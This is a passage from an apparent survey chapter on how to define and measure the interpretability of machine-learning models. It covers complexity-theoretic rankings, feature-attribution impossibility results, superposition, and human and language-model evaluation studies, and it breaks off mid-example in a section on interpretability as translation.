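A full table of inputs and outputs for a model with D yes-or-no inputs has 2^D rows. For the 100-pixel pictures mentioned earlier, that is about 1.3 × 10³⁰ rows, which a computer listing a billion rows a second would need about 40 trillion years to produce. Barbiero and colleagues incorrectly say that this table has more rows than there are atoms in the universe. The usual estimate is about 10⁸⁰ atoms, and a table would need 266 yes-or-no inputs to exceed that. Both tables are far too large for anyone to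 check a criterion row by row.

A high-dimensional model can be understandable despite the size of its table. The 50-of-100 rule, for example, covers all 10³⁰ rows in one sentence. But such rules are rare. There are 2^(2^D) possible tables for D binary inputs and fewer than 2^b descriptions shorter than b bits, so almost every function of 100 inputs has no description much shorter than its table. Any model that fits on a computer, even a network with a billion parameters, is one of the exceptions. To be readable, a model must also be short enough for a person to read, and an accurate model that short may not exist.

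A linear model with 10,000 inputs still has the formula that, according to Räz, makes linear models readable. Each weight still gives the change in the score when one input rises by one unit and the other 9,999 stay fixed. If the inputs are correlated, however, hardly any two real applicants differ in that way. The weights also become arbitrary. If income this year and income last year were always equal, weights of 3 and 0, 0 and 3, or 103 and −100 would all give the same predictions. Something similar could happen with any of the roughly 50 million pairs of inputs.

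Räz would set this problem aside, because each set of weights still describes its own model exactly. That is right for a reader who has one fixed model and wants to know only what it computes. But a bank that names income as the main reason for its refusals would presumably like that reason to still hold after the model is retrained. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that, when inputs are correlated, no ranking of them by importance can match the model, stay the same after retraining, and put every pair of inputs in order. The proof is short. If training can produce two nearly equally good models, one relying more on income and the other more on debt, a ranking that matches the model must put income first in one case and debt first in the other, so it cannot stay the same.

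Unstable importance rankings are common in practice. Caraker and colleagues found them in 68% of 77 public datasets, and when two inputs are interchangeable, either is equally likely to rank higher. They recommend averaging the importance scores over 25 or more models and reporting a tie where the inputs are interchangeable. The average is stable, but the bank used only one of those models to refuse the applicant, and the average may not describe that model.

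Sparsity can mislead readers about which inputs matter. Practitioners use the lasso to make high-dimensional models readable, but when two inputs are correlated, it tends to keep one and set the other's weight to zero. A slightly different sample could have produced a different list of inputs, so an input's absence from the list doesn't show that it is unimportant.

The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of inputs. The 10,000 inputs form about 167 billion triples, any of which could have a joint effect that none of its members has alone. In a 2023 blog post, Jessica Hullman reported a talk in which the computer scientist Ulrike von Luxburg explained how this affects guarantees that an explanation is faithful to the model. Some explanation methods assign a number to every input, every pair, and so on up to groups of n inputs. Such an explanation recovers the model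 faithfully if n is at least as large as the biggest group of inputs that interact in it. For a GAM without interactions, n = 1 is enough, but a reader could understand that model by looking at its curves. A deep network may need terms for more combinations than anyone could read, so the guarantee is least useful for the models that people most need explained.

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, argues that some models are opaque because a company keeps them secret, and others because most people cannot read code. Publishing the models and teaching people to code would solve these problems, but an expert with full access to a large model would still not understand it. Burrell attributes this to a mismatch between mathematical optimization in very many dimensions and reasoning on a human scale. Gradient descent keeps whatever combination of inputs lowers the error, whether or not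 it corresponds to anything a person would think of. If Burrell is right, making a model smaller is not enough to make it interpretable, because a small model may also consist of combinations that mean nothing to its reader.

Neural networks can even become harder to interpret as they shrink, because they can store more features than they have neurons. Suppose a network with two neurons, whose activation is a point in a plane, has to store three features. It can assign them directions 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, it measures how far the activation points in that feature's direction and replaces negative results with zero. When one feature is present at strength 1, its reading is 1 and the other two are −½, which become zero, so all three readings are correct. When two features are present at strength 1, each reads ½, which is wrong. The scheme therefore works well if the features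 rarely occur together. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic found that small networks do learn arrangements like this. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so higher dimensions have room for many more features.

A single neuron then helps represent many unrelated features, so inspecting neurons one by one reveals no clear meaning. Removing neurons would force the features to overlap more, so ranking networks by neuron count can place a less interpretable network above a more interpretable one. Gao's team limited the number of connections instead, which may be one reason its networks were easier to read.

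### Ranking models by how hard they are to question

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, replaced the size of a model with the amount of computation needed to answer questions about it. They considered models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, and three questions about a single prediction:

- *Minimum change*: can one reverse the output by changing at most k inputs?
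- *Minimum sufficient reason*: are there k or fewer inputs whose present values guarantee the output, whatever the other inputs are?
- *Counting completions*: if some inputs are fixed, for how many settings of the others is the output positive?

Suppose a bank gives 4 points for no missed payments, 3 for owning a home and 2 for a long-held job, and approves anyone with at least 5 points. An applicant with no missed payments and a home, but a new job, has 7 points. A single change, such as a missed payment, would reverse the approval by leaving only 3 points. The smallest sufficient reason has two inputs, the payment record and the home, because neither guarantees 5 points by itself. If only the clean payment record is fixed, three of the four settings of the other two inputs lead to approval.

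Anyone can work this out with three inputs, but larger models take more work, and complexity classes describe how fast that work grows. Problems in the class P can be solved in time that grows as a polynomial in the size of the problem. *NP-complete* problems have no known algorithm this fast, and most researchers believe that none exists. *Σ₂ᵖ-complete* problems are probably harder still, since even a machine that could solve every NP problem instantly would probably not solve them in polynomial time. *#P-complete* problems are the counting counterpart of NP-complete problems, and researchers believe they are harder than both NP-complete and Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems.

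Barceló and colleagues call one class of models strictly more interpretable than another, for a given question, if answering that question falls in a lower complexity class for the first than for the second. They compared three classes of models. A *free binary decision diagram* is like a decision tree whose branches may rejoin, but no path tests the same input twice. A *perceptron* is a weighted sum with a threshold, like the bank's points. A *multilayer network* is a neural network with at least one layer between input and output.

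| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Counting completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

For a perceptron, one can sort the inputs by how strongly each supports the present output. Changing the k most supportive inputs is the best way to reverse the output, and keeping them fixed is the best way to guarantee it. Sorting does not help with counting, which requires finding how many combinations of weights reach the threshold. In a decision diagram, one can count by starting at the endpoints and adding up towards the top. But finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for an ordinary decision tree.

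The results support the common belief that trees and linear models are more interpretable than neural networks, except that counting is #P-complete for both perceptrons and networks. Even for counting, Barceló et al. found that a computer can approximate the count efficiently for a perceptron but, under standard assumptions, not for a network. Whether a decision diagram or a perceptron is more interpretable depends on the question. The perceptron is better for finding the shortest guarantee, and the diagram is better for finding how likely approval is.

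Depth also affects interpretability, but the ordinary complexity classes are too coarse to show this because the questions are already hard for networks with a few layers. Barceló and colleagues used a finer scale and proved that, if its levels are distinct, networks with 6 layers are strictly more interpretable than networks with 36 on the minimum-change question. The result applies to networks whose weights have few digits.

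The approach cannot rate a particular model, because complexity classes describe how running time grows across infinitely many models of increasing size. A tree with a billion leaves belongs to a "more interpretable" class than a network with four neurons, though Lipton would rightly prefer the network. An explanation that is quick to compute may also be too long to help. For a perceptron with 10,000 anonymous inputs, a computer can find the smallest sufficient reason in moments, but that reason may contain 4,000 inputs. Barceló and colleagues present their work as a study of how far a formal notion of interpretability agrees with folk wisdom, and do not claim to have found the right one. They regard the notion's dependence on the choice of questions as a weakness.

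### Results from 2025 and 2026

A later paper, *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025), shows that the ranking also depends on whether models are combined into an ensemble, in which several models vote on the output. Combining two linear models makes the standard questions intractable, while several questions about an ensemble with a small, fixed number of trees remain easy. Two trees with m leaves each merge into a single tree with at most m² leaves, which a computer can still handle. But two linear models can set two thresholds on the same weighted sum, which can encode the NP-complete problem of whether some of the weights add up to exactly a given number. If an ensemble has many members, keeping each one small does not make the questions tractable. The result for linear models disagrees sharply with Räz's account, by which two linear models are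 about as readable as models get.

For GAMs, the difficulty of computing an explanation can depend on the form of the inputs. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, found that when each input takes one of a few fixed values, a computer can find minimum changes and minimum sufficient reasons in polynomial time, whatever kind of model computes the curves. When the inputs are continuous, this remains true for smooth curves made of polynomial pieces, but both problems become hard if neural networks or boosted trees compute the curves. A bank with such a model could thus make both problems easy by recording income in three bands instead of in euros.

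Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, tested how many interactions such models can tolerate. They considered sums of small neural networks, each of which receives only a few of the inputs:

F(x) = b + Σ f_T(x_T),

where T runs over the groups of inputs that may interact. If every group contains a single input, one can find a smallest sufficient reason with a number of verification steps proportional to the number of inputs. (Each step proves that the output stays the same while certain inputs vary, and may itself be hard.) If groups may contain more than one input, even up to a fixed limit, the problem can be Σ₂ᵖ-hard, as it is for unrestricted networks. So Räz's fourth dimension does not describe a gradual decline here.

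The problem becomes manageable again if there are few interacting groups and they overlap little. It also becomes manageable if we require a stricter guarantee, one that holds even if the same free input takes different values in different groups. The resulting explanation is always valid but may include more inputs than necessary. On nine benchmarks, Refaeli and colleagues obtained much smaller explanations than standard algorithms did, and their models were more accurate than models without interactions. Explanations can therefore be feasible in practice even though the problem is hard in the worst case.

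Explaining a whole model can be computationally easier than explaining one prediction. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) relaxed the guarantee so that the chosen inputs need to determine the output only with some probability, such as 95%. They then looked for a set of inputs that would lose this guarantee if any input were removed. Finding such a set for a single prediction is NP-hard even for decision trees. For a whole model, where the probability is an average over all cases, it takes polynomial time for decision trees, and also for neural networks if the average is over a fixed dataset.

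The difference arises because adding a fact to the explanation of a single decision can make that decision look less likely. Suppose that the bank approves 80% of applicants but only 10% of those who missed a payment. For an approved applicant who missed one, adding that fact lowers the probability of approval from 80% to 10%. Since the probability can rise or fall as facts are added, the search has no clear direction. Averaged over all applicants, extra facts never lower the probability, so one can remove inputs one by one until the average would fall too low. Such a global explanation is weaker than it sounds, because it lists the inputs that usually determine the output but not how they determine it.

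Some questions about a model are hard to answer in the worst case even for rule lists, the standard example of a readable model. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) proves that it is hard to find a small set of changes that reverses a list's decision. The proof implies that the problem probably remains hard even when the search is limited to very small sets. The search is trivial for the bank's list of four rules and becomes a problem only for long lists, so the theory again describes how difficulty grows with the size of a model, not how difficult a particular model is. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026), an overview of questions about changed inputs, adds that the difficulty of these questions is still unknown in many cases.

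These results are most useful to someone about to require a particular kind of explanation. If a regulator required the smallest sufficient reason for every decision of a neural network, no known algorithm could always find it in reasonable time.

### Interpretability as a restriction on learning

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, left "interpretable" undefined instead of searching for a measure of it. They assumed only that somebody can say, for each model in a set H, whether it is interpretable. The interpretable models form a subset H_I. Requiring interpretability then means choosing the model with the fewest training errors from H_I instead of from H.

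This is enough to examine the widespread belief that interpretability costs accuracy. Let R(h) be the probability that model h misclassifies a new case, and R*(H) the lowest such probability in H. The error of the model ĥ that training selects has two parts:

R(ĥ) = R*(H) + [R(ĥ) − R*(H)].

The first part is the *approximation error*, which even the best model in the set would make. Restricting the set can never lower it, since R*(H) ≤ R*(H_I). The part in brackets is the *estimation error*, which arises because training uses only a sample and may pick a model that fits quirks of that sample. With m training cases, the estimation error is, up to a constant factor, at most about √(d/m). Here d measures the set's flexibility as the largest number of cases that its models can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers with 10,000 inputs, d is 10,001. A smaller set is at most as flexible,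 so restriction often reduces the estimation error.

Which effect is larger depends mostly on the amount of data. A bank with records of 500 loans may predict more accurately with short rule lists, because a flexible model would learn the quirks of those 500 borrowers. With ten million loans, the estimation error is small either way, so restricting the model to short rule lists either reduces accuracy or makes no difference. Those who report a trade-off and those who deny it can therefore both be right about their own data.

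Restricting a model's form can also make learning take more computing time. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of rules with three alternatives, such as "approve if (A and B) or (C and not D) or (E and F)". Such a rule is easy to read, but under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can always learn one if it must output a rule of the same form. Learning becomes feasible without that requirement, because the rule can also be written as a long chain of conditions joined by "and", each of the form "u or v or w", with one item from each alternative. For 100 inputs there are 8 million possible conditions, and an algorithm can efficiently find a chain that fits the data. The chain can compute the same function as the short rule but is much harder to read. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore judge the interpretability of a model's written form, not of its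 function.

Most of the conclusions from this approach hold for any subset of models, including the set of networks with a prime number of neurons. They show what is lost by restricting the choice of models, but not whether the restricted models are easier to understand. The approach also requires a yes-or-no judgment of whether each model is interpretable, which everyone must accept and which cannot depend on the training data. It is a good way to study what is lost by requiring interpretability, once someone else has defined it.

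### One number per input

When a model is too complicated to read, people often settle for a simple summary of a prediction: one number per input, showing how much that input contributed. The best-known method for this *feature attribution* is SHAP, which borrows a formula for dividing winnings among the players of a game. The number for input i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

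where S runs over all sets of other inputs, and v(S) is the average output when the inputs in S keep their present values and the rest vary. In words, one reveals the inputs one at a time, notes how much the average output moves when input i appears, and averages over every possible order.

SHAP has two properties that made it look trustworthy. It is *complete*, meaning that the numbers it assigns to the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over some reference cases. It is also *linear*, meaning that if the model is a sum of functions that each take a single input, each input gets the number it would get from its own function alone. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that these properties can make the numbers useless for the questions people usually ask.

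The idea is visible with a single input. Suppose that a bank's model uses only income. Completeness then forces the attribution to be

φ = f(x) − average of f.

If the applicant's score is 0.5 and the average score is also 0.5, income gets an attribution of zero. But the score may rise steeply, fall steeply, or stay flat around the applicant's income, as long as the scores of people with very different incomes bring the average to 0.5. The applicant therefore can't learn from the zero whether a raise would help. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that for any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, there is a model that has both.

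They stated the consequence as a limit on guessing. Imagine a user who sees only the attribution and has to decide whether the score rises or falls with income. Let the specificity be the user's lowest chance of being right about any model in which it rises, and the sensitivity the lowest chance for any model in which it falls. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A user who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin already achieves equality, with ½ for each.

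The theorem needs two assumptions. Some of the reference cases must lie outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about, which is nearly always true. The set of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any given behaviour near the applicant with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models don't, and attributions are reliable for them. The theorem doesn't rule out methods that are not both complete and linear. For example, the model's slope at a point gives the right answer for a sufficiently small change in one input.

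Since the theorem concerns the worst case, explanation methods might work better on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight standard datasets, training ten networks on each. They checked whether the methods could be used to predict if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and a similar method, integrated gradients, did little better than chance. Methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case being explained could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was close to chance. So a simple summary of a complicated model does not provide the advantages of a simple model, even when the summary satisfies exact and reasonable-looking conditions.

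Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model many times on altered inputs. The what-if explanations that the Court of Justice suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet case fit this advice, since two runs of the model are enough to check one. But finding the smallest change that would have altered the output is the minimum-change problem, which Barceló and colleagues proved NP-complete for neural networks.

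## Can interpretability be measured by what people can do with a model?

One way to measure a model's interpretability is to give people a task and see how well they do it. A computer can calculate other measures, such as the number of rules in a model or how hard its decisions are to explain, without involving anyone who uses the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim started from the idea that the user is part of the criterion when they defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present a model "in understandable terms to a human".

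### Three kinds of evaluation

In *application-grounded* evaluation, the people who will use a model try it on their real work. A bank could have loan officers decide applications with and without an explanation of the model's advice, and count the mistakes in each group. Doshi-Velez and Kim also suggest measuring how much an explanation written by another person helps. Such a study directly tests what the bank wants to know, but experts' time is expensive and the result may not hold for other jobs.

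*Human-grounded* evaluation simplifies the task so that lay people can take part. In *forward simulation*, participants see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In *counterfactual simulation*, they also see the output and say what change to the input would alter it. Later researchers usually ask the easier question of what the model will do with a given altered input. These tests require only the right answer, whereas Lipton's simulatability required a person to work through every calculation.

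In *functionally grounded* evaluation, researchers measure a formal property of the model, such as its number of rules, without testing people. The method is easy to run and repeat, but it is evidence about understanding only if experiments with people have already validated the property. Without those experiments, a team whose algorithm halves the number of rules has shown only that its rule lists are shorter. Simplified human tasks must likewise be validated against real ones, because a loan officer's skill at predicting the model's output matters to the bank only if it leads to better loans.

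Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed collecting results in a large table, with real tasks as rows and methods as columns, and searching it for the factors that determine which methods work for which tasks. They admitted that every cell would require an expensive study.

### Interpretability as improvement

Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures*, turned performance into a formal definition, which they revised a year later in *TIP* (2018). It concerns a *target model* M_T, which may be a person or a simple program, and a procedure P that passes information to it. M_T belongs to a class H, such as all weighted sums of the same ten inputs. After receiving the information it becomes M_T′, which must still belong to H. If e is the expected error on some chosen distribution of cases, P is *δ-interpretable* when

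e(M_T′) ≤ δ · e(M_T).

The information usually comes from a more accurate complex model. A smaller δ is better, and a δ above 1 allows the target to get worse. Dhurandhar and colleagues compare P to a teacher, M_T to a student, and the researcher to a parent who tests the student before and after the lesson. The condition on H prevents the trivial solution of replacing the student with the teacher. If the target is a weighted sum, for example, P may change its weights but may not add a product of two inputs.

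Suppose a loan officer misjudges 20 applicants in 100. After studying a short rule list extracted from the bank's neural network, she misjudges 12 in 100 new ones. The smallest δ that satisfies the condition is 12/20 = 0.6. Dhurandhar and colleagues calculated δ for an earlier study in which 47 students judged from symptoms whether patients had a disease. They used 0.5, the error from guessing, as the students' starting error. With a *decision set*, a collection of rules that each apply independently, the students were right 97% of the time, so δ = 0.03/0.5 = 0.06. With a decision list they were right 82% of the time, so δ = 0.18/0.5 = 0.36. But nobody had measured how well the students did without the rules. If they already knew enough medicine to be right 70% of the time, the figures would be 0.1 and 0.6.

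A lesson can be valuable even when its δ is close to 1. An engineer at a semiconductor factory studied a list of at most four rules, found a problem with the gas flows, and raised the share of wafers within specification from 80% to 81%. The share outside specification fell from 20% to 19%, so δ = 19/20 = 0.95, yet Dhurandhar and colleagues say such gains are worth billions of dollars. So δ can rank two procedures only if the target, the cases and the measure of error are the same.

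Dhurandhar and colleagues also defined a version that takes robustness into account. Let e_T be the error on an ordinary test sample and e_R the error on an altered one, for example with noise added. A procedure is *(δ, γ)-interpretable* if it also satisfies

e_R(M_T′) − e_T(M_T′) ≤ γ · [e_R(M_T) − e_T(M_T)],

so that γ limits how much extra error the alterations cause. One of their examples is a technique for retraining a neural network to resist deliberately misleading images, which had a δ of 1.27 and a γ of 0.8. The retrained network made more mistakes on ordinary images but suffered less from altered ones. No person understood anything better as a result, so the definition can stray a long way from what people usually mean by interpretability.

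The definition is also weakest when the target is a person. Nobody can specify the class H for a loan officer. If she copies the network's decisions, her error falls to the network's, and it is unclear which condition she has broken. Her error is also measured on borrowers, so a true fact about them would lower it even if the network made no use of that fact. The general form of the definition does not even require a complex model. Dhurandhar and colleagues reply that an observer who cannot ask the target what it has understood can only look for a change in performance. That is reasonable, but the task has to be the right one. If a researcher wants to know whether someone understands the network, the "correct answers" should be the network's own outputs, even when they are wrong. δ then measures how much an explanation improves that person's ability to simulate the network.

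### Interpretability as agreement

Pan and Zhang (2021), in *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models*, also use the symbol δ, but for a tolerance. For them, a model B is δ-interpretable by a user A on an input x if

dist(f_A(x), f_B(x)) < δ,

where f_A and f_B are the outputs of the user and the model, and dist is some measure of distance. The degree of interpretability is the share u of inputs on which this holds. If an officer and a model would make the same decision on 900 of 1,000 applications, u = 0.9. Nobody has to learn anything.

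Disagreement between the officer and the network lowers u but can improve Dhurandhar's δ. Suppose the officer is wrong about 20 applicants in 100, and the network is wrong about 10 of those 20 and right about everyone else. They disagree on ten applicants, so u falls to 0.9. If the officer learns from those ten cases, her error halves and δ is 0.5. A network that matched all her decisions, including the mistakes, would have a perfect u, but she could learn nothing from it. Likewise, a chess program scores badly on agreement when it plays moves that no grandmaster would choose, even if grandmasters later learn from them.

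Two systems can also agree for different reasons, so Pan and Zhang offer a stricter definition. Each intermediate result in the model must lie within δ of a corresponding step in the user's own process, although the user may have extra steps. They concede that nobody can write that process down. A person may recognize a handwritten 4 by its strokes, which can be grouped in more than one way, or at a glance. In practice, Pan and Zhang train a network layer by layer and ask a user whether each unit matches a meaningful concept, so applying the strict definition depends on the user's opinion.

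### Experiments from 2018 to 2023

The best-known experiments on what people can do with models are several years old, and none involved a large language model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested two properties that most people expect to help, few inputs and visible workings. In four preregistered experiments, 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model had either two inputs (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants could see either its weights or only its predictions. The predictions were almost always the same for everyone.

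In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at predicting its output. But their own price estimates were no closer to the model's than those of people with the eight-input black box. Following the model would have made their estimates more accurate. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same results.

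The harm was avoidable. In the third experiment, 1,000 people made their own estimates before seeing the model, and the gap disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. In the fourth experiment, they warned some of the 800 participants that the apartment was unusual. Visible weights made no significant difference among participants who saw the warning, but the gap returned among those who didn't.

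These results complicate the argument that a doctor could catch the pneumonia model's error about asthma by reading its weights. Participants could see the bathroom weight and still missed its consequence. But the researchers had used that weight to find apartments the model would get wrong, so visible weights do help someone who is looking for errors. A criterion based on simulation alone would have ranked the clear two-input model highest, even in the experiments where visible weights made people worse at correcting a serious mistake.

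Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations help people predict the outputs of neural networks. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Thirty-two students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics took 39 tests between them and gave 2,166 responses. They predicted the same outputs before and after seeing explanations. The networks were wrong on half of the original cases, so participants could not succeed by working out the true answer.

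Only two of the five explanation methods had a clear effect. LIME, which fits a small weighted sum to a network's behaviour near one input, raised accuracy on the income data by 11.25 percentage points from an average of about 71%. In Dhurandhar's terms, δ was about 0.6. A method that compares each case with a prototype raised accuracy on altered inputs by 9.53 points from about 63%. These results are weaker evidence than they appear, because Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold about one would look significant by chance even if no method worked.

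*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether the individual units of image classifiers become easier to understand as models grow. The study used 767 units from nine models, the largest with 13 times as many parameters as the smallest. Participants saw pictures that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then picked which of two new pictures would activate it more. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers. When the examples were natural photographs, participants were right about 80% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. They did no better on models with more parameters or more training data.

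Even the 80% overstates what people understood, because the new pictures were the ones that activated the unit most and least in the whole dataset. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme pictures for two of the models, accuracy dropped sharply. When they also replaced the example photographs with computer-generated ones, it fell almost to chance. The participants had learned what the unit does at its extremes, which is a small part of its behaviour.

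### Human studies from 2026

Faithfulness is a common formal proxy for interpretability, and Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested whether people benefit when it improves. They showed 200 people curves with one stretch highlighted and asked whether a simulated AI would label each curve A or B. The simulated AI labelled a curve A if a certain stretch contained a peak and B if it contained a valley. Depending on the group, the highlighting covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of that stretch. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants made 20 predictions without feedback.

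| Correctness of the highlighting | Average accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would get 50% of the predictions right. The two worst groups, whose explanations were 55% and 70% correct, did about equally badly, so improving an explanation method from 55% to 70% would raise its correctness score without helping these users. It remained unclear whether improving from 85% to 100% matters. Even perfect highlighting did not help everyone. In that group, 23 of the 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, while many of the others stayed near chance.

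Language models can explain their answers in sentences, so counterfactual simulation can test whether an explanation helps a reader predict the model's answers to related questions. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers that dolphins swim and explains that all aquatic animals swim. A reader will then expect it to answer that starfish swim too. If it answers no, the explanation has misled the reader, even though the answer about dolphins was correct. Researchers often stick to yes-or-no questions because nobody can predict the exact wording of a longer answer.

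Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran such a test with 28 people and GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Participants saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a related question, first without seeing its explanation and then after seeing it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a δ of about 0.95. The change ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 6, depending on how Hong and Roth had altered the question, though they call the improvement consistent. With so few participants, an average gain of 2 points could easily be due to chance.

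### Language models in place of people

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing every unit of one small network their way would take over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Many researchers therefore use a language model as the participant. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) uses a standard score of this kind for the dictionary entries of sparse autoencoders. A judge model reads texts that activate an entry, writes a description of it, and predicts for each of M new texts whether the entry will be active. The score is the share of correct predictions,

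(1/M) Σ 1[ŷ_m = y_m],

where y_m records whether the entry was active on text m, and ŷ_m is the judge's prediction. Others test explanations of whole models this way. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a second model learns to imitate the first from its explanations, and the score is its gain in accuracy over a baseline.

Doshi-Velez and Kim's rule requires that these judges be checked against people. For *C²R* (2026), three people repeated a judge's task on 30 dictionary entries. Their predictions matched the judge's 97.3% of the time, and the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.74. But in Hong and Roth's study, the judge matched people's yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time, not much better than a coin toss, so a judge that can replace people on one task may not be able to on another.

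The choice of judge can reverse the result. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that explanations from every language model tested helped other models predict its behaviour, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained models to explain their own unusual behaviour and tested the explanations on five judges of different strength. These helped the weak judges but hurt the strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. So the same explanation can have a δ below 1 for one user and above 1 for another.

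### Prediction without understanding

Anyone who can multiply can predict a calculator's output without knowing how its circuits work. Similarly, people can predict a language model that is usually right by answering the question themselves. *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark for explanations of language models, points out that an "explanation" containing only facts about the subject could therefore raise a simulation score, even if the method that produced it had no information about the model's internals. Hase and Bansal's selection of cases removes this shortcut. *ALMANACS* addresses a related shortcut by testing predictions on a different kind of input from the ones explained, so that interpolating between known examples is not enough.

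Such precautions make it harder, but not impossible, to predict a model without knowing how it works. Baer and colleagues asked participants to describe the rule the AI used. Of the 23 people who predicted well with perfect highlighting, only 12 named it, while nine described a wrong rule and two reported none. Some of the 11 may have learned the rule without being able to put it into words. Still, a high simulation score is weak evidence that someone knows the mechanism, even when it is a single rule about peaks and valleys. An inspector looking for a hidden rule that applies only in rare cases needs to know the mechanism, though an applicant who wants to know what the bank will decide may not.

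People's reports of how well they understand a model are worse evidence than their predictions. In Hong and Roth's study, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5 when participants saw the explanations, but accuracy hardly changed. In Baer's two worst groups, 40% and 37% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although their predictions were close to guesses. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people's ratings of an explanation predicted whether they would answer correctly. A company that surveyed its users could therefore report that its explanations work when they have only made people more confident.

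### Which users, and which inputs?

All these results depend on who took part and what they had to do. Performance can still serve as a criterion, because a definition can take the user and the task as inputs. Dhurandhar and colleagues modelled such a definition on the theory of computation, which classifies problems by the kind of machine needed to solve them. Researchers could claim, for example, that a rule list reduces loan officers' errors in predicting the network to 0.6 of their previous level when the officers have ten minutes to study it. Another team could test that claim, and a figure of 0.9 for applicants would be consistent with it.

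Someone still has to choose the user and the task. A bank that wanted a good score could test its most experienced officers on its easiest cases, much as the most extreme pictures in the vision study made the units look better than they were. Anyone can recompute δ exactly when the target is a linear model, but when the targets are people, a study yields an estimate with a margin of error, for a group that may not resemble next year's users.

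No study can test every input of a high-dimensional model, but a random sample can still give a good estimate of an average. The margin of error depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the number of possible inputs. With 1,000 random inputs, one can estimate how often a user predicts the model correctly to within about 3 percentage points, which is enough to compare two methods. But if the user is wrong about one input in 10,000, a sample of that size has a 90% chance of containing none of these errors. Someone who has to certify a model's behaviour on every input therefore needs a proof, and a proof requires a formal description of the user.

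## Can interpretability be defined as translation into a person's terms?

Proving anything about what a user can do with a model requires a mathematical description of the user. The simplest is a function that takes what the user knows about a case and returns what the user would conclude. Pan and Zhang compared the outputs of such a function directly with a model's, which works only if the user and model use the same terms. A loan officer thinks in phrases such as "missed a payment", whereas a model may work with unlabelled numbers, so a translation has to connect the two.

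*Neural Interpretable Reasoning* (Barbiero, Marra and colleagues, 2025) introduces the idea of interpretability as translation with a story about Donald Duck. He is cold and has lost the manual for his thermostat, which has a wheel with eight positions. He turns the wheel to 6 and sweats. He then tries 4, expecting the room to be cooler, and is comfortable. He knows nothing about electronics, but he has translated position 6 as "high heat" and position 4 as "medium heat", and can use this to work out how he will feel. Under the paper's proposed test, a system is interpretable to a user who can interact with it and accurately forecast its outputs.

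### A square with two routes

In August 2025 Barbiero and colleagues turned this test into a definition. Let m be the model, h the user's own way of reasoning, and τ a *translation map*, which takes the model's inputs and outputs to the user's terms. The model is interpretable to the user through τ if, for every input x,

τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)).

This can be drawn as a square, with the model's input at the top left, its output at the top right, and their translations underneath. The top edge stands for running the model, the bottom edge for the user's reasoning, and the two sides for translation. Two routes lead from the top left to the bottom right. One can run the model and translate its output, or translate the input and let the user reason from it. If both routes always lead to the same answer, the square *commutes*, and the model has what Barbiero and colleagues call *inference equivariance*.

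In one example, a model receives two numbers, X₁ and X₂, that describe a picture of a zero or a one, and outputs a third number, Y. Someone guesses that X₁ means "one", X₂ means "red" and Y means "even".

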